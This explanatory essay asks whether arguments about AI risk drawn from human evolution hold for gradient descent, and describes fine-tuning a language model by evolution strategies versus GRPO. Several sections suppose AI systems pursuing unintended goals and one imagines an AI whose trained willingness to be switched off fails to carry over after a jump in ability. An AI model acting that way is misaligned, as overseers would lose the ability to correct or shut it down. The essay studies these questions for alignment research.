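# Using evolutionary fine-tuning to test the differences between evolution and gradient descent

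## What do the arguments from evolution say about AI?

Evolutionary fine-tuning adjusts an artificial intelligence (AI) model after its main training. A program makes many copies of the model, changes each copy at random, scores each copy on a task, and moves the model toward the changes that scored well. Almost all AI models today are trained by gradient descent, which calculates the direction in which to change a model instead of trying changes out. Since 2025, researchers have been able to run evolutionary methods on language models with billions of adjustable numbers, so they can train the same model both ways and compare the results.

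Several well-known arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous are based on human evolution. Proponents argue that natural selection produced creatures that do not pursue what it selected for, and whose abilities then went well beyond anything it had selected for, so AI training may do the same. Critics answer that gradient descent differs too much from natural selection for human evolution to be any guide. Experiments can now test some of the differences they cite.

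### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection makes inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce more common over generations. It needs variation and competition. Macmillan's *Evolution*, a textbook chapter, names two main sources of variation: mutation (random errors in copying DNA) and sexual recombination, which gives each offspring a new mix of its parents' genes. Most mutations are harmful, but a few improve an organism's chances, and even a tiny advantage can help it compete when food and mates are scarce.

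Biologists measure success in this process by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism passes on its genes, counting the copies its relatives carry. Relatives count because they often carry the same genes, so a gene that leads an animal to help raise its sister's young can spread even if the animal has no young of its own.

Gradient descent works on a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights start out random and the outputs useless, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains in its plain-language account of training. Training then repeats one step a great many times. The program runs the network on a sample of data and measures the error. For every weight, it calculates how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. Then it shifts all the weights a little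 in whichever direction lowers the error. With θ for the weights, L for the error and η for a small step size, the step is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L, the gradient, is the list of those sensitivities, one per weight. The general name for a procedure that changes a network's weights during training is an optimizer. Gradient descent is one optimizer, and the evolutionary methods are others.

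Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the arguments from evolution for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page of the book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they write that evolution and gradient descent both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". The parameters are genes in evolution and weights in gradient descent. Nobody designs the machinery that produces the behavior, and both processes keep whatever works.

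A reward is a number that scores something a model did. A program might give 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, or people might rate how helpful a reply was. Reinforcement learning is training that changes the model's weights to raise its average reward. The reward acts on the weights from outside the model, and the procedure doesn't require the model to have any concept of it.

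A pretrained model is a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This teaches it grammar, facts, ways of reasoning and a good deal about how people behave. It will continue any text a user gives it, but it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further, using example answers or rewards, to adapt it to a narrower purpose. It normally takes far less data than pretraining, and the model already has most of its abilities and concepts when fine-tuning begins. Experiments on fine-tuning therefore study how training redirects an existing mind-like system rather than how it creates one from scratch.

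### The argument from goals

The standard academic statement of the argument from evolution is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a network that, as a result of training, searches through possible plans for those that score well by some criterion inside the network. This criterion may differ from the one used in training, and the paper uses evolution as an example. According to the paper, plants only carry out heuristics that natural selection has favored, while humans also plan toward goals and so can do things entirely new in evolutionary history, such as building computers. But people place little explicit value on how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

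Contraception is the more familiar version of the example. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that the human brain produces sexual pleasure whether or not the sex can lead to reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares use food to explain why in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of their supplement. Human ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Evolution could find genes that tied pleasure to the taste of sugar much more easily than genes that encoded a concept of health, and in the ancestral environment the taste of sugar tracked calories well enough. With later technology, people learned to make sweeteners with no food value, so sweetness no longer reliably tracks calories.

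Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection favored human traits by a single measure, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. In the environment where this happened, human behavior served that measure fairly well.
3. Humans did not acquire fitness as a goal. They acquired desires for things that used to go along with it, such as sex and sweet food.
4. Once their abilities and surroundings changed, people pursued those things at the expense of fitness, as with contraception.
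5. Gradient descent is like natural selection in the respect that matters: it keeps whatever internal machinery scores well in training, without regard to what that machinery aims at.
6. So an AI that training has shaped to score well will probably acquire some goal other than the intended one, and will act on it when its abilities or surroundings outgrow those of training.

This outcome is usually called goal misgeneralization. The system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a program that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A program that aims at red objects earns the same reward in every training maze as one that aims at doors. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two programs go to different places. Since both goals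 earn the same training reward, something else must determine which one the network learns, and the optimizer is one candidate.

Critics dispute several of the premises. Some reject the third because humans clearly care about children and have spread over the whole planet. The essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* replies with a thought experiment. Suppose someone offered to kill you and replace you with an entity that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. A true fitness maximizer would consider this about the best offer imaginable, but almost everyone would find it abhorrent. This reply seems right, and humans could have spread widely without aiming to. The essay also distinguishes the claim that humans don't maximize fitness from a much stronger one, which a reader could doubt while accepting the first, that an AI that valued goodness only in the way humans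 value fitness would produce a bad future.

The first premise is weaker. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist suggests that natural selection in effect trained humans to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease. By that description, people ended up wanting roughly what they were selected for. A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* concedes that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy shorthand but still finds the analogy reasonable. Describing the target more loosely narrows the gap between what was selected for and what people want, but doesn't close it, because contraception prevents mating from producing offspring however the target is described.

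The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise, which is only that two processes are alike in one respect and is not about biology as such. Nearly every critic of the argument attacks this premise.

### The argument from speed

The second argument is about abilities. Soares first made it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where he observes that humanity reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection among rocket engineers. Whatever made human brains good at surviving also made them good at rocketry. Measured by airspeed, altitude or cargo capacity, he writes, the record of life on Earth is "sharply kinked" by the arrival of one species. He expects AI to go through something similar, a "sharp left turn", in which a system suddenly begins to work well in fields far from its training, but its alignment (the fit between what it pursues and what its developers intended)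 fails to keep up.

Soares expects an AI's skills to generalize better than its goals. Systems can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many kinds of task, so very different training tends to produce the same general competence. He sees nothing comparable that would move a system's goals toward those its developers prefer. He imagines a company that has trained its AI to accept being switched off, with good results in every test. After the sharp left turn, the AI's skills carry over to the new situation, but its willingness to be switched off does not.

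Others put culture at the center of the story. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay written to refute the argument, first restates it as a claim about two nested processes. A slow outer loop (natural selection) built an inner learner (the human brain) that gained abilities much faster than the outer loop could supply them. With culture included, the premises are:

1. For most of the history of life, abilities grew at the pace of genetic change.
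2. Natural selection eventually produced brains that learn a great deal within a lifetime and pass much of it on through culture.
3. Human abilities then grew far faster than genes could change, across many fields at once and without selection for those fields.
4. The growth did not bring human goals any closer to fitness. People who came to understand fitness did not adopt it as their aim.
5. AI training is also an outer loop, and may produce an inner learner that gains abilities much faster than training supplies them.
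6. So an AI may undergo a sudden, broad rise in ability that its alignment does not survive.

The fourth premise comes from the argument from goals. Without that premise, the conclusion would be only that AI progress may be abrupt. The argument from goals does not depend on abrupt progress, since a system could drift from its intended purpose even if progress were smooth.

Soares himself does not rely on the second premise. He lists culture among his opponents' explanations for the jump in human capabilities but does not argue the point there, saying that he is summarizing his view rather than defending it. The disagreement matters because if general intelligence alone caused the jump, any sufficiently general AI might repeat it. If culture caused it, by letting each generation keep what the last had learned, the argument needs something in AI training that has been similarly constrained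 and could suddenly be released from that constraint.

It is also hard to say what would count against the prediction. Soares says that an AI's good answers to moral questions would not change his mind much. A technical understanding of intelligence might, he says, and so might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, but he cannot specify those thresholds in advance.

### Evidence and illustration

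People use human evolution for two purposes in these arguments, and often confuse the two. The first is as evidence that an outcome is likely. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* calls the human case "empirical evidence" and "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence". But it is a single case, and every difference between evolution and AI training that could affect which goals arise or how fast abilities grow makes it weaker evidence. If natural selection led to stray goals for reasons that don't apply to AI training, the human case is not evidence for or against AI training leading to them too.

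The other purpose is to illustrate that an outcome is possible. Humans are a counterexample to the general rule that a system will want whatever its training rewarded, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. This holds despite the differences between evolution and gradient descent, because the rule was supposed to cover all such processes. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* calls evolution a "perfectly fine example" of how a model may not have the goal of maximizing its reward and may not even know what the reward is. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more. In a footnote they call their comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny.

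Evolution is easy to use as an illustration, but the illustration establishes little. In the dialogue, the pessimist says he has refuted the idea that training on a reward produces a mind that pursues it, and the optimist immediately agrees that the idea was a bad one. She claims only that some kinds of training produce predictable goals and that developers can choose those kinds. Human evolution is not a counterexample to that claim. A critic can always fall back on a rule about gradient descent in particular, and then only evidence from AI systems will settle the matter.

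*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* also rejects evolution as an illustration. It argues that if the mechanism behind the human jump is known, and AI development lacks it, there is no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting AI. It compares the case to a car company whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, from which other car makers have nothing to learn. This is persuasive against the argument from speed, where the essay names a specific mechanism. It is less persuasive against the argument from goals, where the illustration relies only on the fact that evolution and gradient descent both favor results regardless of the motives behind them.

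The 2025 restatement leans toward treating evolution as evidence about AI. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) paraphrases the book as claiming that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want outside those conditions. The supplement goes further and predicts that any method of growing a superintelligence will run into complications of this kind, even one with no parallel in biology. But it also stresses how much the method matters. Gradient descent, it says, should not be expected to give the same results as natural selection, even in a training environment exactly like that of early humans. These positions are compatible because the particular goals may depend heavily on the optimizer even if every optimizer produces a gap between intended and actual goals.

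### Changing only the optimizer

Humans and AI models differ at once in their architecture, their environment, and whether genes or weights are optimized, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* contends that direct evidence from AI systems, even poor evidence, is now worth more than the analogy with evolution. Such evidence can also bear on the analogy itself, because evolution can train neural networks too, as Buckman notes in passing in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*.

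To run the test, researchers fine-tune two copies of one pretrained network on the same data and with the same reward. They train one with gradient descent and the other with an evolution strategy, the method of random changes and scores described at the start, until both earn about the same reward. Then they put the copies in situations where the intended goal and its stand-ins call for different actions, like the maze with blue doors, and see which each copy pursues. They can also track abilities throughout training to see whether either copy improves in jumps where the other improves smoothly.

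If the evolved copies chase red objects and the gradient-trained copies go to the doors, then the choice of optimizer matters, and human evolution becomes weaker evidence about ordinary AI training. If both kinds of copy go wrong equally often, critics of the analogy can no longer base their objection on the difference between random search and calculated gradients. They would need to point to something the experiment held fixed, such as how much feedback the reward gives or the fact that natural selection shapes the brain only indirectly, through the genome.

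## Which differences between evolution and gradient descent are said to matter?

Critics of the arguments from evolution disagree about which difference between natural selection and gradient descent invalidates the comparison. The table sorts their objections into six groups, some against the claim that AIs will acquire unintended goals and others against the claim that AI abilities will suddenly jump. The last column concerns the experiment of fine-tuning one pretrained language model twice, once with gradient descent and once with an evolution strategy (ES).

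| Difference | Argument it is meant to block | What one would see if it mattered | Does switching to ES vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection tries random changes and gets one score per individual. Gradient descent calculates a correction for every weight. | Goals | Copies trained to the same reward by the two methods pursue different goals in new situations | Yes, directly |
| A genome builds a brain, which then learns. Gradient descent sets the weights themselves. | Both | Networks grown from a small evolved code acquire different goals from networks with directly set weights | No, an ES also sets the weights |
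| Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. A network keeps what training adds. | Mainly speed | Abilities jump when learners start passing on what they learned, and otherwise grow smoothly | No |
| The traits that selection favors keep shifting, and organisms compete. An AI's objective stays fixed. | Goals | Goals stray further when the reward shifts during training or depends on rivals | No, both copies get the same reward |
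| Nobody directs natural selection. Developers choose the data and the rewards. | Goals | Adding training cases that separate the intended goal from its stand-ins removes most failures | No |
| Genes cannot represent the concept of fitness. Pretrained models already represent human concepts. | Goals | Models that have the intended concept before fine-tuning adopt it as a goal more often | No, both copies start with the same concepts |

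Swapping the optimizer changes only the first row. The ES still adjusts the weights of an existing network, and people still choose the data and the reward.

### Random changes and calculated corrections

An animal's survival and reproduction amount to a single score for its whole genome, and the score does not show which genes helped. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares say that natural selection could add only a handful of bits of information to the human genome per generation. Gradient descent calculates the effect of billions or trillions of weights on every batch of text, and they think it learns more from a thousand batches than natural selection adds to the genome in a thousand generations.

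The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* uses this difference to explain why human desires are so scattered. If the only feedback is which genes became common, many different sets of drives will do equally well, and accidents of the environment will determine which set evolves. Developers can give an AI as much feedback as they like. Pretraining fits a language model to billions of examples of what it should output, so accidents have much less influence on the result.

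This argument combines two differences, the amount of feedback and whether the optimizer calculates a correction from it. Pretraining provides plenty of feedback, and gradient descent calculates corrections from it. In reinforcement learning, a model may write a page of reasoning and receive a single 0 or 1 for it, and gradient descent has to calculate its correction from that one number. Replacing gradient descent with an ES at this stage removes the calculation but leaves the feedback as sparse as before, so the experiment can test whether calculated corrections matter but not whether rich feedback does.

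There is also a reason to expect the optimizer to matter little. When several goals would earn the same training reward, a common explanation of which one the network learns is that simple behaviors take up large regions of the space of possible weight settings, where training tends to end up. If this explanation is mostly right, the network's design largely determines which goal it learns, and a random search should usually end up in the same regions. The objection from blind search would then be much weaker.

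Some people argue that gradient descent is more dangerous than natural selection because it changes all the weights together. They say natural selection changes one thing at a time, so every step must be useful by itself. They think gradient descent could build a complicated mechanism that is useful only once complete, and planning toward an internal goal might be such a mechanism. The argument seems doubtful, because gradient descent also follows whatever lowers the error immediately. Comparing gradient descent with an evolution strategy (ES) would not test it, because an ES also changes all the weights together.

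### Genomes, lifetimes and training runs

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks gradient descent should be compared to learning within a brain rather than to evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares the human genome to the code for training an AI to play Pac-Man. Learning over a lifetime corresponds to running that code, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained player. Evolution corresponds to the engineers who wrote the code, so natural selection has no counterpart in the training run.

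Byrnes also argued that engineers would not use an automated search to do evolution's work of designing a learning algorithm. Automated search is good for finding programs that need little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm can take a supercomputer weeks to run once, but its principles are simple enough for people to work out. He therefore doubted that an automated search would do the main design work on a general intelligence that could then operate with the search switched off. Large language models have come closer to this than he expected. People wrote the learning algorithm, as he predicted, but gradient descent found the procedures by which the models reason, and the models can answer hard questions with their weights frozen.

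Part of this dispute is about how much of the human mind is innate. The more of it is innate, the more natural selection looks like a process that trains minds directly. In an answer on *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Byrnes contrasts his view with that of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give less weight to learning within a lifetime. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to these psychologists.

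If the genome only sets up a learner, it was very hard for natural selection to control what the adult would want. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could reliably specify a brain that will want something highly abstract as an adult, regardless of its experiences growing up. Selection's failure to do so is then weak evidence about a method that adjusts the brain itself. The equivalent in AI would be trying to give a model the right goals by choosing only its architecture and training settings, which no one proposes.

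Yudkowsky and Soares also think the genome matters, but they argue that the difference critics find reassuring leaves gradient descent without one of the causes of human kindness. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, and all the inherited instructions for building a brain had to fit in it, which strongly favored simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them actual friends were a simpler way to achieve this than genes encoding a complete guide to when to fake friendship. A model trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate patterns of friendly talk, so it can produce such talk with less need for actual friendliness.

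Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, prefers to compare AI training with how a person's values develop from the brain's reward system. Yudkowsky has called human evolution the only case we know of in which an optimizer produced a mind with other goals. Turner replies that this has happened billions of times, since each person's values differ from what that person's brain rewards. So his comparison, like the one with evolution, doesn't support the idea that a system will want whatever its training rewarded. But it provides far more cases than evolution does, and in most of them the person ends up with recognizably human values.

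In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope applies the same idea to the contrast between ancient and modern people. He rejects the usual account, in which evolution trained humans on the savanna and then "deployed" them in cities, because no brain was trained in one place and used in the other. Every person learns afresh from their own surroundings, and someone who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it. Ancient and modern humans are therefore two training runs on different data, so we should expect them to behave differently. One critic did not find this reassuring, since future AIs will also be new systems, trained on new data with new methods. Pope answered that a system's goals can only come from its data and training methods. On this view, whoever controls the data and methods also controls the goals, and the question becomes how much control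 developers really have.

Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture, which let humans pass on what they learned. Without culture, animals lose nearly everything they learn when they die. AI training has no such loss. An ES does discard its changed copies after scoring them, but little is lost because those copies have learned nothing of their own.

### Is fitness a target?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, rejects the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. He argues that selection acts on traits, and that fitness is a number biologists calculate to express how strongly selection favors each trait. His main example is the peppered moth. Most peppered moths in England were once pale, which hid them from birds. When factories blackened the cities, dark moths became harder to see and grew common. When the pollution fell, pale moths took over again. Biologists would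 say that selection favored the fitter moths throughout, but the color it favored changed twice.

He makes the point with some arithmetic. Suppose a breeder wants pale moths, and color depends on one gene with a pale version and a dark version. Each moth carries two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder allows all 36 of the palest to breed, 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest. If each of these passes on 100 copies of the gene, the fitness of each version (copies afterward divided by copies before) is

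pale: (36 × 100 + 36 × 50) / 120 = 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: (36 × 50 + 8 × 100) / 80 = 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The pale version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. Sotala says it would be odd to describe this breeder as optimizing for fitness, because she was selecting for paleness, and any trait she preferred would have had the higher fitness. The same equations apply when birds do the selecting.

Selection can reduce average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbors and takes their water and nutrients. Once every bush has become a tree, they all shade one another and spend energy on trunks instead of fruit, so they leave fewer offspring than the bushes did. Selection can also produce cycles, as it does in some bacteria. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote kills off its rivals. The poison is then a waste of energy, so selection removes it. The antidote becomes useless and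 disappears too, which makes the poison worth having again.

Sotala also denies that people have abandoned what selection favored in them. Sex alone was never enough, because neglected babies die, so selection must also have favored wanting children and caring for them. It also favored many other desires, which people have always weighed against having children. Infanticide is older than contraception, and fieldworkers among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, counted 54 cases in 141 births. In one 2022 survey, 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, so a large majority had or wanted them. Sotala infers that an AI trained steadily toward one thing might keep to it better than humans have, since selection gave humans competing aims.

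A commenter accepted most of the biology but not the conclusion. A breeder first picks a color and then arranges for moths of that color to reproduce. In the wild, the surroundings determine which color helps moths survive, and that color spreads. If dark moths spread whenever darkness aids survival, and pale moths whenever paleness does, then survival and reproduction describe what is being selected better than any color could. This seems right, because one rule predicts both shifts in color.

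The commenter added that what gets rewarded can also change during AI training. AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go, might have been rewarded early on for a trick that beat weak opponents, but no longer rewarded for it once they learned to counter it. Sotala replied that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning all along, while selection on the bacteria went from favoring the poison to opposing it. But one could equally say that the bacteria were "rewarded" for surviving all along.

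The strongest reply is that an AI could start behaving very differently even if its drives stayed the same. Some human drives, like the one to blink, closely determine behavior. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave people to reason out what to do, so they can produce completely new actions when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, so when people eradicated smallpox, it looked from outside as if they had suddenly acquired a new goal.

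Sotala conceded a weak form of the argument from evolution, that a behavior can continue after it stops having the effects that selection favored it for. He still rejects the strong form, that evolution shows an AI will probably depart from its intended goal beyond recognition. The remaining disagreement is about how far an AI would depart from that goal, and a single species provides little evidence about this.

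The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AIs would have no drive to dominate because they are not products of natural selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, presents this as the optimists' case and notes that others consider it false reassurance. An ES would be a poor test of the argument because it compares the scores of model copies that never interact, so none of them gains by deceiving or harming another. To create that competitive pressure, researchers would have to train models against rivals, which they could do just as well with gradient descent.

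### Breeders and developers

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a fairly weak analogy, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. If people had been breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks humans would quite likely be both, across the whole range of current human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans continued the program carefully, he thinks it might not break down until the humans it produced were far more capable than we are.

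A fuller version of this proposal, published in 2026, uses dogs as its example. A breeder controls the environment in which animals are selected, much as AI developers choose training text and rewards. Since domestication began, dogs have acquired a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and the breeds that attack people unprompted were mostly bred for aggression. According to the proposal, gradient descent has two advantages over breeding: it doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation, and it can instill far more complicated concepts. It also has an advantage over human upbringing, because nobody can choose what a child's brain finds rewarding. The proposal includes the caveat that superintelligent dogs might be both good and bad for people, since they could decide to replace their owners with better ones.

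The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives two examples of breeding going wrong, though. Insects selected for small populations began eating larvae instead of having fewer young, and hens selected for laying more eggs than their coop-mates bullied their neighbors into laying less. The optimist answers that such results surprise only a breeder who has not thought about what the selection rewards. That is fair for the hens, because scoring the whole coop's output would have given bullies much less of an advantage.

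A staff member at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, speaking personally, gave a reply that is harder to answer, which is that training constrains an AI only in the respects that someone tests. Tigers, similarly, are bright orange because their prey have trouble telling orange from green. Selection kept tigers hidden from deer but left their color free to become conspicuous to any animal that sees orange. AI developers also know much less about what they start with than dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal that varies in fairly predictable ways and still couldn't get pugs without the breathing problems.

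Pope answers a similar worry in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* by arguing that natural selection could not have penalized a taste for ice cream, because the ancestral environment had no ice cream. Developers who see a model do something they dislike can penalize it. This helps only with failures they see in time, and I think most of the disagreement is about how many failures will go unseen and how bad those will be.

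ES fine-tuning is closer to breeding than to natural selection. A breeder can only work with traits that already exist in the stock, which is why nobody could breed an animal to speak English. ES fine-tuning likewise starts with a pretrained model that already has most of its abilities, makes random changes, and selects among them by a standard that people chose. Comparing it with gradient descent therefore shows how calculated corrections differ from something like selective breeding, with developers involved in both.

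### Having the concept

Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so no gene could have made them want it. A language model, however, is trained on a great deal of text about what people value before fine-tuning. Pope argues that developers can build on this exposure, while evolution had nothing comparable to build on. The 2026 breeding proposal makes the same point, noting that a current model can give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness or a sensible list of what people want from a dog.

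Ancestral humans did have some concepts that would have served nearly as well, such as the concept of a grandchild. A person who planned everything around having as many grandchildren as possible would have come much closer to maximizing fitness than people actually do, yet selection did not produce such people. So a missing concept cannot be the whole explanation. Someone who thinks the difference matters can reply that the concept of a grandchild forms in the brain during life, and the genome has no simple way to locate it and attach a desire to it. Gradient descent changes the same weights that hold a model's concepts, so it may be able to make that connection.

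Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model can predict friendly people without being friendly, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Christiano, who is more hopeful than they are overall, agrees that an AI learns an accurate picture of the world more robustly than it learns to be nice. The 2026 proposal also grants that understanding is different from motivation, but argues that training can link the two. As evidence, it cites models that recognize a distressed user's irrational belief and gently question it.

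Both copies start as the same pretrained model, so changing the optimizer doesn't change the concepts they start with. But evolutionary fine-tuning does apply random variation and selection to a mind that already understands what the selection is for, which never happened in nature. If such a model still acquires unintended goals, a lack of concepts can't be the reason.

### Do the differences affect the moral?

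The general reply from defenders of the analogy, made by the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, is that natural selection and gradient descent do differ, but not in ways "relevant to the morals I draw". The strength of this reply depends on which moral is being drawn.

The most modest lesson is that a good training score does not show what goal a system has learned. None of the six differences refutes this. In the maze with red doors, a gradient computed from the reward provides no better way to distinguish between the two goals than random search does. The problem arises even though the reward is fixed and the program has no genome, and a program that has the concept of a door might still pursue red instead. Developers can add blue doors, but only if they notice the problem.

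A thought experiment makes the same case without natural selection. Suppose an engineer named Ev designed the human brain 100,000 years ago, intending people to spread their genes. She gives it a powerful learning algorithm and sensible rewards, including pain for injuries and pleasure for sugar, tests it on the savanna, and leaves. When she returns, people are drinking cola, exploring video games from their chairs and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she installed. Her genome plays the part that Byrnes gives it, and there is still a gap between what she intended and what people do. But Ev did not stay to correct her mistakes, and Christiano's case for breeding depends on developers doing that.

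Most defenders want to conclude more than this, either that stray goals are likely or that abilities will jump. The general reply is much weaker for those conclusions. If human abilities jumped because culture let learning survive the learner's death, that difference explains the whole jump and can't be dismissed. Developers who look for failures and retrain must lower the chance of stray goals by some amount, but human evolution can't show how much, because nobody was looking for failures. If fine-tuning can attach a model's motivation to a concept it already has, that would also lower the chance by an unknown amount. The reply works better against the objection that evolution's target shifted, because several goals can score equally well under fixed rewards too.

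Yudkowsky and Soares can't apply the general reply to the genome without qualification, because they argue that the genome's small size helped make people kind. They can still rely on their view that every optimizer leaves some gap. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay by a critic, comes close to this view. It accepts that evolution and gradient descent can both instill values that are useful for a while and later turn out badly, but argues that their different mechanisms limit which values those can be.

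Evolution searches randomly, while gradient descent calculates its corrections. If the general reply holds for this difference, the two copies in the fine-tuning experiment should go wrong about equally often.

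## How is a language model trained with an evolution strategy?

Training the evolved copy in that experiment became practical in September 2025, when a team led by Cognizant AI Lab released a method for fine-tuning every weight of a large language model with an evolution strategy (ES). *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised version, and most later work builds on it.

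Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s to optimize technical systems. Rechenberg's 1965 version compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one, according to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026). Later versions replaced that choice with a weighted average over many offspring. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues used the averaging version to train neural networks on Atari games and control tasks.

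The networks of that period had a few million weights at most. Qiu and colleagues write that researchers then used populations of 10,000 or more, though *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest population in the Salimans work at 1,440. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies to train models with billions of weights, although most people had assumed that models of that size would need far too many.

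### One step of training

The method has three main settings: the population size N (how many changed copies of the model the program scores in each step), the noise scale σ (how large the random changes are) and the learning rate α (how much each step changes the model). Qiu and colleagues set N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 in their main experiment.

1. The program draws N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N. Each list has one number for every weight in the model, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
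2. For each list, it adds σεᵢ to the current weights θ, has the changed copy answer a batch of problems, and records a reward Rᵢ for the batch.
3. It standardizes the rewards by subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation s, so that Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / s.
4. It moves the weights by α times the score-weighted average of the noise:

θ_new = θ_old + α · (1/N) · (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

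Each copy always gives the same answer to the same problem, so any difference between two copies' scores comes from their weights. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Programs usually pick a token at random according to those probabilities, but here the program always picks the most probable one.

Storing 30 noise lists for a model with 7 billion weights would take 30 times the memory of the model, so the program stores only the seed of each list, a number from which the random number generator can reproduce the list. The program adds the noise to the model one layer at a time, scores the changed model, and subtracts the same noise. Since the program never calculates a gradient, the hardware only has to run the model.

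### The same step by hand

Suppose there are only four copies, with rewards of 20, 10, 6 and 4. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is √38, or about 6.16. The table shows how the step changes a single weight, using made-up noise.

| Copy | Reward | Standardized score Z | Noise on this weight ε | Z × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.62 | 1.0 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | −0.65 | 0.5 | −0.32 |
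| 4 | 4 | −0.97 | −1.0 | 0.97 |

The last column adds up to 2.27, an average of 0.57. The update multiplies this average by α = 0.0005, so the weight rises by about 0.00028. For comparison, the noise raised the same weight by 0.001 in copy 1.

Copy 2 scored the mean, so it has no effect. Copy 4 scored lowest, and its noise had lowered this weight, so its contribution to the update raises the weight. The four rewards come from a forum post about the method, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, which divides each reward by the total instead of standardizing. That gives shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, so even the worst copy would move the model toward it. Standardizing moves the model away from copies that score below the mean. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without standardization and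 reported higher rewards with it.

The program repeats the calculation for every weight, using the same standardized scores each time. A real step uses 30 scores to update billions of weights.

### One GRPO step

The usual gradient method for this kind of training is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO keeps the weights fixed while one model answers the same prompt several times. The answers differ because the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

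If four answers earn 20, 10, 6 and 4, GRPO standardizes the rewards in the same way and gets the same 1.62, 0, −0.65 and −0.97. It then assigns each answer's score to every token in that answer. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of each token. In the first update after the model has answered, the weights move in the direction

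(1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yᵢ,ₜ)

where G is the number of answers, Aᵢ is the standardized score of answer i, Tᵢ is its length in tokens, and π(yᵢ,ₜ) is the probability the model gave to its t-th token after the prompt and the tokens before it. The tokens of the first answer become more probable, and those of the third and fourth become less so. If the program makes further updates from the same answers, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved a set fraction in the desired direction. Many versions also penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

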